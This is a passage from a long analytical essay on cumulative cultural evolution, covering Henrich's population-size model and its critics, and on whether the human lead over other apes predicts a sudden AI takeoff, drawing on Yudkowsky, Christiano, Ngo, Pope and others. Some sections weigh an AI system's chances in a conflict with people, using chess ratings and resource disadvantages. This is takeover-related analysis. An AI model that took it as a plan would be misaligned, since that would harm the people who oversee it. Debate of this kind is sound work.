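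The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived on Tasmania when Europeans arrived. From that figure, Henrich put *N* at 800 to 1,000 for any one skill, leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different skills. A population of that size would keep improving a skill with an α/β of 7 but slowly lose one with an α/β of 8. This matches the archaeological record, in which stone tools improved and bone tools disappeared. But nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools. Henrich hoped archaeologists would measure them by experiment. Without those measurements, the model can fit many different patterns of loss.

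The Tasmanians might also have given up tools that were no longer worth the trouble. Henrich argues against this by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had fishing nets, sewn bark canoes, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

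Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on something rough. At the time of European contact, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, Tasmanians should have stopped making baskets before they stopped making bone points.

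This is a serious objection, and it shows how much of Henrich's longer list of losses rests on comparison with the mainland. He wrote that the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing tools. The two sides also disagree about the same canoes, which one paper calls "seaworthy" and the other describes as crude rafts. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian evidence, and they left that evidence for a separate paper.

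### Do people copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or only what most people do, larger populations preserve skills no better than smaller ones.

Henrich's 2004 paper had already considered learners who copy the expert only part of the time and their parents otherwise. In that case, his formula makes change slower but leaves the critical population the same. However, the formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, since it gives no change when everyone copies parents. If copying a parent loses as much as copying an expert, the critical population rises steeply. For a skill with α/β of 7, and with half of all learning coming from experts, it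 rises from 616 to about 380,000. The truth probably lies in between, since parents have years to correct a child's mistakes.

Henrich and colleagues reply that learning usually happens in two stages. Children first learn from their parents, then from someone else if that person is clearly better. The Aka, who forage in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, yet young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters. Among farmers and foragers in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos no longer matched those of their parents, so asking people whom they learned from probably overstates the parents' influence. This evidence makes some preference for skilled teachers very plausible, but it doesn't show that people find the best teacher, which is the assumption behind the numbers in Henrich's model.

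Researchers have also disagreed about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues note that people can practise more or put up with a slightly worse tool. A group whose nets catch 90 fish instead of 100 might well keep using nets, especially if it has fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail abruptly. For example, someone who forgets how to make a bowstring can't use a bow and has no reason to teach anyone to make arrows.

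### Comparisons between societies

If larger populations accumulate more knowledge, they should have more elaborate tools. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, tested this on Pacific islands, where water limits contact between groups and makes it easier to tell who could learn from whom. In their sample of ten societies around the time of early European contact, the smaller populations had less complicated tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, found the same relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

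Most studies of hunter-gatherers have not found that population size explains how complex their tools are. According to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), several surveys found that environmental risk predicted tool complexity better than population density did. People who face a higher chance of going hungry may put more effort into specialized equipment. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported an effect of size.

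Henrich and colleagues object that most of these studies used census population, whereas the model's *N* is the number of people who share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. The objection is fair, since Henrich had defined *N* this way from the start. But this definition also means that census data can't refute the model, and testing it properly requires records of contact, which rarely exist for past societies.

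The two supportive studies in Vaesen's count have a weakness too, because neither controlled for specialization. Larger societies usually have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can master difficult tools because they practise one craft all day. Better tools can also feed more people, so larger populations may partly be a result of better technology.

### Groups in the laboratory

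Experimenters can fix a group's size and control what each member sees. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups of people how to make two virtual tools, a simple one that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the complex tool permanently and fall back on the simple one. Henrich's model predicts this kind of loss, which occurred even though participants could choose whom to copy. A second study, which Nature reported alongside this one, also found that larger groups were better at maintaining and improving knowledge.

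Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the conclusion depends on whether one analyses individuals or whole groups. A group retains a skill as long as one member can perform it, even if the average member is poor at it. What the group retains seems the more relevant measure for accumulation over generations.

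A later experiment found a disadvantage in having more people to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier makers. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people learned from a single maker, and even then they improved only about as much as when individuals practised alone. Those with more makers had access to better planes, but may have had too much to remember to work out what made them good. Henrich's model doesn't include this limit, because its learners always identify the best person.

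Who can see whose work also affects how knowledge accumulates. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups tried to produce a virtual remedy for a virus. In some groups everyone could always see everyone else's solutions, while others were split into subsets whose members mostly saw only one another's work. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58 per cent developed the complex remedies under partial connection and none did under full connection.

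When people can see everyone else's discoveries, they tend to copy whatever looks best early on, so they all explore the same path. Separate groups explore different paths, and occasional contact lets them combine their discoveries, but too much separation prevents this. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) modelled populations with different degrees of fragmentation in *Divide and conquer* and found that an intermediate level produced the most accumulation.

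### Combining ideas

Henrich's model follows a single skill that gets better or worse. Much invention, however, combines existing things. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, built on Indian machines for separating another type of cotton and on existing milling machinery. Guglielmo Marconi's radio built on physicists' experiments with electromagnetic waves.

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Two isolated groups that each have ten ideas, with none in common, can therefore try 90 pairs between them, but 190 if they meet. Most pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the good ones.

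*Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) describes a model of how knowledge accumulates, in which groups invent separately and migrants carry ideas between them. In the model, small changes in population size had disproportionately large effects on the number of innovations a group held. In a version where some new combinations of ideas let the land support more people, the population grew and accumulated still more innovations.

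In Henrich's formula, the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of population, so each doubling adds the same modest amount. But when people recombine ideas, extra people can contribute more in a large group than in a small one, provided that they bring different ideas and someone can sort through the results. The experiments used small groups and simple tasks, so they can't show which description fits a whole civilization.

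### Brains and culture

The models so far treat people's brains as fixed. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) ask how brains and culture could have grown together. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it spreads only if its benefits, such as helping its owner find more food, outweigh that energy use. When a group knows more, individuals who can learn and remember more have a greater advantage, so larger brains spread. A group with larger brains can then hold more knowledge.

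This feedback was hard to start in the researchers' simulations, which would help explain why few species have gone through it. When most individuals started out learning from others, large brains and reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, but only if transmission fidelity was above 0.85. When most individuals started out learning for themselves, which the researchers consider more plausible, fidelity had to be close to perfect. They acknowledge that they chose assumptions unfavorable to social learning, so these thresholds are not estimates for real animals.

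The barrier exists because an animal that gives up its own trial and error to imitate its neighbours gains little if they know no more than it could discover by itself. The barrier is lower for a species that already copies a good deal. It may help explain why bees and chimpanzees can learn skills that they could not invent, yet have not accumulated anything like human technology.

### Learning how to learn

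Many researchers think that people evolved special abilities for social learning because genes and culture changed together. In the usual example, dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk, and those genes encouraged more dairy farming. In the same way, a growing stock of culture could have favoured genes for imitation.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes instead that people learn from others how to imitate. She calls imitation and understanding other minds "cognitive gadgets", meaning mental tools that culture has shaped. In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) describe how this could have begun. In their account, genetic change gave early humans bigger brains, longer childhoods and better working memory, but no abilities specialized for culture. Children learned useful skills from their parents, and the skills spread because those who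 had them raised more children. Some dolphins in Western Australia may be at this stage. They wear sponges on their beaks while probing the sea floor for food, and daughters seem to learn the habit from their mothers.

Next, on this account, children learned from their parents whom to watch, and later learned explicit rules, such as going to a particular person to see how to make a handaxe. Good techniques could then spread as people copied them, even if their users didn't have more children. This made knowledge accumulate much faster, and imitation improved along with everything else people passed on.

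Birch and Heyes present this as a hypothesis that deserves testing, and their order of events is partly conjecture. In *Instinct or gadget*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber questions the choice that Heyes offers. He argues that a skill may have an evolved basis even if people acquire it from their culture. For example, children must learn a particular language from others, but they may do so with abilities that evolved for the purpose.

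At least some methods of learning are clearly cultural. Reading is only a few thousand years old, far too recent for natural selection to have built a brain area for it. It lets people learn from teachers who are dead or far away. A society that invents a better way to learn can therefore pass on knowledge more accurately and draw on more teachers within a few generations, while its members' brains stay the same.

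## Does the human lead over other apes predict an AI lead over humans?

If better ways of learning can transform a society without changing anyone's brain, the human lead over other apes may depend less on brains than it seems. Forecasts about AI often rely on that lead because it is the clearest known case of one species becoming vastly more powerful than its close relatives.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives a recent version of the analogy. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module to explain why only they have reached the Moon. The human brain has some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that it is three or four times larger. Many small changes to our ancestors' brains were enough to open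 an enormous gap in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that small improvements to AI systems could probably do the same. They call this a threshold effect and compare it to a pile of uranium, where the outcome changes completely as the average number of further fissions each fission causes rises smoothly from just below one to just above it.

### What the difference in brain size shows

In 2013 Yudkowsky had put much less weight on brain size. He thought the fourfold difference showed very little, because humans and chimpanzees almost certainly differ mostly in how their brains process information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, had been enough to produce humans, they would probably have evolved sooner. Differences among people also support this view, since the mathematician John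 von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, apparently without a brain twice as large.

AI models offer a rough test of what size alone can do. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, or five fourfold increases in a row. The models became much more useful, but none of those increases opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Tripling the size of a mind evidently doesn't guarantee such a leap, although weights aren't equivalent to brain tissue and a threshold could still lie ahead.

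Yudkowsky takes the growth of the human brain as evidence against the view that each step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware than the last, which is one reason people give for denying premise 4. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better mental processes had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, their brains should have shrunk to save food. Their brains grew instead, so he reasons that extra tissue must have become more worthwhile as the processes improved. However, Muthukrishna's simulations suggest that extra tissue also became worthwhile because there was more and more culture to learn. In that case the growth of the brain is partly a result of accumulation, and is weaker evidence of how easy it is to improve a mind.

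### Was evolution selecting for culture?

Paul Christiano responded to the analogy in 2018 by arguing that natural selection had hardly favoured chimpanzees that were better at making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, because these skills do little to help them raise offspring. It is therefore unsurprising that some fairly simple change would make a chimpanzee much better at them. Passing on knowledge also benefits a group more than the individual who does it, and evolution does not select traits because they will help distant descendants.

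AI developers, by contrast, keep selecting for usefulness. If a simple change made AI systems much better at accumulating knowledge, developers would adopt it early, while the systems were still weak in other ways. Usefulness would then rise fairly smoothly, even though it jumped for humans.

Christiano's smooth path is still fast. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. He is not certain of this path, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

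In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, split the reply into two claims. He gave a 50 per cent probability to the claim that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He described both numbers as hard to define in any meaningful way.

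On the first claim, Ngo weighed three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. The right-hand column shows what each would suggest about AI.

| Main reason other animals lack these skills | Ngo's credence | Suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human memory, reasoning and social ability | 40% | A jump |
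| Natural selection does not directly favour the skills | 45% | Smooth progress |
| The skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | A jump |

Ngo's argument that culture was once of little use draws on the mathematics of copying. A small gain in accuracy lets a skill pass through many more people, so a modest gain in memory or attention could suddenly make culture useful. A commenter objected that some skills are harder than others. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so an animal whose copying improved would acquire skills one after another, and the total might rise smoothly even if each skill arrived abruptly. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought accurate copying would matter more where some skills depend on others.

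Selection might fail to favour language because a speaker needs a listener, the listener may be deceived, and someone who shares useful information may get nothing back. Yet many animals help one another despite similar obstacles, often starting with their relatives. Ngo found it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved such help but not the beginnings of culture, if culture would have served them better. He still gave the most weight to the explanation based on these obstacles, because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

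Ngo was more doubtful about the developers. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described their limits. Computers keep getting cheaper while a field overlooks an idea, so the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it. If they train models on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader ability follows, they are selecting for the wrong thing, much as evolution did. But Ngo also noted, in Christiano's favor, that people can fill the gaps in what an AI system can do, so a lopsided system is still useful, while a wild animal has to manage everything by itself.

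One commenter thought these numbers should have changed Ngo's view much more. If Christiano's reply needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, its chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. Ngo answered that he was four steps into a chain of arguments and rebuttals, and that each step made him less sure he was still discussing what mattered. Other readers thought the first claim supported the opposite conclusion. If a simple change turned an ape into a human, they said, that is a reason to expect simple changes to transform AI as well. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant something that selection for culture could achieve in perhaps 100,000 years, far less time than separates humans from chimpanzees.

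Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to describing the human case as an oversight. He compared it to studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra quickly. Someone who measured only his algebra would see a sudden jump, but he had been learning physics, not overlooking algebra. Similarly, evolution was selecting for offspring. Shah questioned whether a monkey with a slight gift for culture would have more children, and said that Ngo's case would be stronger if he could show that developers are not selecting for intelligence or culture either.

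Shah's test is better than asking how clever developers are. Developers plainly select for some kind of intelligence, but it is less clear whether they select for the ability to build up knowledge, since an hour-long test with no earlier work to build on doesn't measure how much a system would improve over a year. An ability that few tests measure could stay weak for a long time and then improve quickly once developers trained systems for it.

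### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the same point in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at general ability, but he thought the human case was still evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also build a nuclear reactor, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy that our ancestors never practised. Evolution did this by adding relatively few genes to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's way of life. He concluded that there must be places where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability", meaning that a small change produces a large gain.

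He also argued against assuming that something nearly as advanced should have nearly as much effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. He asked where to find the company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. For Christiano's forecast to come true, he argued, developers must first find a kind of AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, then spend those years without finding one general enough to build its own successors.

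Christiano replied that AI systems would become gradually more useful in each field until their output matched people's. At some point they would double the overall pace of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so AI would overtake human researchers at about the time its contribution equalled theirs. He saw no reason for AI to go straight from adding almost nothing to doubling its abilities in seconds.

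They disagreed about Go in a similar way. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the leading human players, added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in performance. Christiano thought increased spending would explain much of the jump, because a large team had moved into a field where individual programmers had done most of the work. He expected fewer surprises of this kind once companies were spending heavily on every promising approach.

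Yudkowsky's argument shows that a small change can produce a large jump in ability, because it has happened at least once, but not how likely AI developers are to meet such a change suddenly. Christiano gives a reason to expect warning, but it depends on developers being able to recognize and train for the abilities that matter. The steady improvement of AI models since 2021 doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expected less capable systems to do impressive things before any sudden takeoff.

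### What changes if culture explains the lead

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly discuss what individual minds can do. Stout and Hecht (2017) report that researchers have long been divided between explaining human culture by greater individual intelligence and explaining it by culture itself. If the cultural explanation is right, it is a mistake to base the analogy on a comparison between AI and individual human minds. People have drawn opposite forecasts from the cultural explanation.

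The human lead over other apes may be weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI, because nothing in the development of language models corresponds to a species discovering culture for the first time. Chimpanzees lacked both the skills to learn from a culture and a culture worth learning from, and each lack kept the other in place. Once our ancestors escaped this trap, their skills and culture could grow together, and that growth eventually looked explosive. Language models were never in the trap because their developers trained them on an enormous stock of human writing from the beginning, so a model that learned better from text always performed better. That stock also grows slowly compared with the models, at least until AI systems write a large share of it themselves.

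The dates support this account. People had modern brains long before they had farming, and for most of that time their power over the world was modest by later standards. Even the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for people, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects using human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI.

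The opposite forecast is based on Muthukrishna's model, in which the feedback between brains and culture starts only once individual learning (one's own trial, error and reasoning) is good enough to give others something worth copying. This weakens Christiano's reply, because progress was abrupt even though selection had favored the ability to acquire useful knowledge all along. If AI systems are below a similar level, they may improve slowly until their own discoveries are good enough for other systems to build on, and then very quickly.

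These forecasts differ on which half of the process AI systems are missing. If apes mainly lacked a stock of knowledge to learn from, the human leap is no guide to the future of AI systems, because they already have such a stock. If the important step was becoming able to add to the stock, AI systems cannot complete it just by reading everything people have written. A system could know a great deal of chemistry and still lose what it found in the laboratory yesterday. The supplement suggests such a threshold when it mentions long-term memory and continuous learning as weaknesses that may be holding AI back.

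The case for a jump has its own problem, which is that language models learned in a different order from the one in the model. In the model, individual learning comes first and makes copying worthwhile, but developers first trained language models to predict human text and only later trained them extensively by trial and error. People also have to pass on knowledge because they die and can each remember only so much, whereas an AI system need not die and can run on more computers. An AI system might go a long way on individual learning alone, or it might start to gain from sharing at a point we can't predict from the human case.

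### Steps that can be taken only once

Vinding makes a more general objection to the analogy, which would apply even if AI systems had started with no culture. He counts symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no store of knowledge outside their heads and use no energy beyond what they get from food, while people have libraries and power stations. AI systems could build more of both, but no one can repeat the step from having none to having some.

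He applies the same reasoning to understanding. People already have theories that explain most of what they see around them, such as the motion of the planets and the history of life, and improving those theories will probably matter less than having them in the first place. So he rejects the idea that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. Unlike a chimpanzee trying to understand people, someone who knows physics, economics and game theory can work out a good deal about a much more capable mind, including how it might compete with others and the limits on how much it could compute.

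The human lead over other apes is less clearly a step from zero in tools than in language. *Chimpanzee material culture* reports that chimpanzee communities have different sets of tools, and that their surroundings do not fully explain the local differences. It calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers in obtaining food "surprisingly narrow". This supports Vinding's view that most of the human lead appeared between early and modern humans. But it also suggests that the lead came more from thousands of years of compounding than from a single step, and compounding can continue after the step is over.

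Yudkowsky had considered the idea of a one-time gain in 2013, and answered that people may have only just crossed the threshold. They can talk, but they cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another, or make a thousand Einsteins who share their thoughts. If perfect sharing is 100 per cent, people might be at 1 per cent. In that case, most of the possible improvement lies ahead, and AI systems that copy themselves exactly are better placed to achieve it.

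He also gave the best reply to this, which is that the first 1 per cent of sharing might be worth more than the other 99. A thousand creatures that share a little knowledge could outdo a hundred million that share none, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand outdo a hundred million that share a little. Against that, he pointed to the printing press, which only made passing on knowledge cheaper and more reliable, yet the gains that followed seemed to exceed those from speech or writing. The example is some evidence that improving an existing ability to share can matter more than first acquiring it, but about three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the Industrial Revolution, and many other things changed in that time.

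Yudkowsky found it much harder to believe that humans had reached a limit in the kinds of ideas they can understand. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so even human minds differ in what they can grasp. He was willing to accept that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but saw no reason why all the important ones should be in the past.

### The evidence from chess

Vinding also argues that the best humans may be closer to the limits of ability than the comparison with chimpanzees implies. People who expect a rapid takeoff sometimes picture a scale of intelligence on which chimpanzees score 60, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, with AI soon scoring many hundreds. On that scale, AI should pass through the whole human range almost at once.

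Chess ratings let him compare such distances. In the Elo system, a difference in rating predicts a score. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should expect to win a share of the points equal to

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a draw counts as half a point. A beginner rates about 300, and Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. Carlsen would then be some 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997.

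That history is good evidence that the human range can be wide, and it fits Christiano's expectation that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI won't outclass people. Carlsen is 700 rating points behind, so the formula predicts that he would score less than 2 per cent, equivalent to three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. A gap that looks small compared with the distance from beginner to champion is enough to decide almost every game. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11 of their chess program, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the program would need about seven seconds for the whole game.

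Chess programs have also kept improving since Vinding wrote. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, released later in 2020, gained about 130 points over version 11. In 2026, Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and the September release then added up to 44 more. These three releases alone added as much as 220 points, and programs were already far above Carlsen before the first of them. Gains against an older version can overstate gains against other opponents, but the estimated ceiling of 3600 now looks too low.

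Current ratings cannot show exactly how much too low that figure is. For ordinary chess, the testing group CEGT rated Stockfish 17.1 at about 3683 in July 2025, and CCRL (2026), another testing group, rated it at 3792 in its list of fast games. Pohl (2026), who runs a third list, sets the program at 3854 and measures others against it. He notes that no realistic human-scale ratings exist for programs that play so far above human level. The top program in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reaches 4101, but in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

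Chess favours the better player more than most conflicts do, because both sides start with equal forces and nothing outside the game affects the result. An AI system in conflict with people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have. Even a chess grandmaster can lose to a club player when starting without a queen or rooks.

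## Have AI systems already had their gain from human culture?

An AI system in conflict with people might lack money and factories, but it would have human knowledge, because developers train AI models on much of what people have published. Pope argues that this is a reason not to expect AI systems to leap ahead as people did. In his account, people leapt ahead when they stopped losing nearly everything each generation learned. AI developers never threw away that much, so they cannot get the same gain by stopping.

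He was answering a forecast called the "sharp left turn", in which AI training eventually produces a system that learns by itself far faster than training could teach it, and its abilities then improve rapidly in many fields at once. Its proponents often cite evolution, which took millions of years to produce human brains that then outpaced it.

### The loss that culture removed

What most animals learn is lost when they die, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes, but people pass on part of what they know.

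The part of a brain's learning that culture preserves can be tiny and still matter, because brains learn much faster than genes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates (small changes in response to experience) per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so each brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection, by his count, makes one. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns, it gains some 120,000 updates per generation, and Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

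The figures are rough, and the two kinds of update are hard to compare because a generation of natural selection tests variants of many genes at once. But the conclusion leaves a lot of room for error, since on the same assumptions culture would keep up with genes even if it retained only one part in 1.2 billion.

AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. To waste as much as evolution did, they would have to create a huge number of learning systems, run each for billions of steps, make one small change to the design, and delete everything the systems had learned. Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. If he is right, putting all of that power into training instead could at most have doubled the computing used for the final run, far less than a factor of 100,000.

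Developers train each new model from scratch, so they discard the work that went into earlier ones. Pope replies that reusing this work would add little, because each leading model takes many times as much computing as the last. If each model took ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have taken about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

In a reply to Pope, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out a different loss. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, then open a new conversation and find no trace of it. What the model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as what an animal learns is largely lost when it dies. AI systems now have an enormous number of conversations. If they began to keep and share what they learned in each one, they would be removing the same kind of loss that humans did, which Pope thinks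 caused the human leap.

### What made human culture take off

Kulveit's main objection is that if passing on what one has learned is so valuable, and evolution produced so many ways to do it, it is odd that no species before humans got the benefit. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, the young imitate them, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal does something and when it sees another animal do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for copying.

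Pope's own figures make the puzzle harder, because they imply that an animal that kept even a billionth of what it learned should have gained as much from that learning as from its genes.

One answer is that these channels of inheritance reach a limit. A young bird that learns its parents' song has an advantage over one that must invent a song, but the hundredth generation of learners starts no further ahead than the second. This kind of inheritance adds a fixed amount to what genes provide, while human culture adds an amount that keeps growing. The distinction fits Morgan and Feldman's view that animal traditions run out of possibilities. But it only describes what changed, without explaining what kept human culture from reaching a limit too.

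Kulveit mentions several candidates, including language, trade between specialists, and fire, which lets people spend less energy on digestion. He also makes up a deliberately silly one, in which any human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits of information can cast a useful spell. These ancestors could have ample capacity to pass on the spell and still gain nothing until one of them happened upon it, and then the change would be sudden.

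If a single discovery set off the human leap, AI systems could also be one discovery away from a jump, however much human writing they had already absorbed. Kulveit objects that Pope's conclusion requires knowing how culture took off, and that nobody knows this. He doesn't claim that a single discovery was the cause.

### Is the human leap still evidence?

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. In the first, AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress speeds up sharply at about the time they contribute more than people do. In the second, AI systems seek out new data that would give them useful abilities. A system built to get better at bioengineering, for example, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would introduce a learning process thousands of times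 faster than the one before it. He also expects narrower gains, since each new field would need new data.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that both routes look a good deal like culture. He compared AI systems doing AI research to people working out how to train other people, and AI systems seeking out data to people preparing lessons for their children. He also saw no reason for the gain to be small, because an AI system that could do a researcher's job would do it faster than a person and in many copies at once.

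Pope also imagined a carmaker run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He argued that other carmakers could learn nothing from its accidents. Mowshowitz answered that if a leading carmaker really did this, people would learn something important about how far they can trust carmakers.

He argues more convincingly that the actual history of civilization must count at least a little in favour of a sudden leap in AI. If civilization had instead taken millions of years of slow, steady improvement, that would surely have counted against one.

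Under Mowshowitz's essay, Pope put his answer in terms of probability. Let G be the claim that general features of learning systems cause such leaps. By Bayes' rule, the human leap changes the odds of G like this:

odds of G afterwards = odds of G before × P(leap | G) / P(leap | not G)

Pope thinks the loss and recovery of learning would have produced the human leap whether or not G is true. The probability of the leap is then close to 1 in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the leap is no evidence about AI. But suppose someone gives G a 30 per cent chance and thinks the leap would have been half as likely without it. The ratio is then 2, and the leap should raise their estimate of G to 46 per cent.

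The dispute therefore depends on how much of the human case Pope's mechanism explains. Kulveit's doubts are a good reason not to set the ratio at exactly 1, but they don't show that it is large. This means "no evidence" is too strong a description, and "weak evidence" seems about right.

### Knowledge that AI systems have but cannot yet use

Another of Pope's readers accepted his account of human history but still expected AI to get a boost from culture, because a system can read a library without being able to use it. Early humans had very little culture to exploit when they first became able to, whereas an AI system that became much better at using what it had read would have all of science to draw on. The reader called this a "massive culture overhang", meaning a large stock of unused culture that would bring a great gain at once to whoever learned to use it.

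To show what might be missing, the reader imagined copying his or her own mind at the age of 12 and giving the copies 1,000 years to study the whole internet. They would probably produce nothing of value. Copies of the same mind at 19 would probably fail too, but they might produce something extremely useful. They would have the same material as the younger copies but more of the judgement needed to plan their studies, divide the work, and build on earlier insights without accumulating errors.

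A second reader doubted that any such gain would be sudden. Developers already use existing models to filter training data and write more of it. If each model is somewhat better at this than the last, AI systems benefit gradually.

A system that learns to exploit an overhang of stored-up resources advances quickly until it has used the best of them. After that, it can advance only as fast as it produces something new. AI systems' gain from human culture could therefore be large and sudden but temporary, unless they can also add to that culture.

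### Models as libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that AI systems cannot gain such an advantage, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know about a product. It leaves out most of that knowledge, but people can act on the price without understanding how the product was made. A large model similarly sums up text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of millions of earlier writers.

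On this view, a large model is no more an intelligent agent than a library catalogue is. Such a model can have enormous effects, as print did, but it depends on people for new knowledge. Farrell and colleagues write that people, unlike these models, perceive and act on a changing world, form new ideas of how it works, revise those ideas as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models should be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about anything entirely new.

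If this is right, premise 2 is false in the sense that matters. AI systems could help people accumulate knowledge faster, perhaps much faster, but they could not build up a stock of their own. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a machine could never make discoveries, though they judged all existing systems to be very far from having the human abilities that discovery requires. They also thought large models might reveal connections across human knowledge that no person had noticed.

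AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, was already one clear exception. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes how it learned only by playing against itself, without any human games, and both rediscovered human strategies and went beyond them. People then learned from the machines. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely changed between 1950 and 2016, but it rose suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. Some of the players' new moves differed from both AlphaGo's moves and earlier human play, so people were building on what the program had found.

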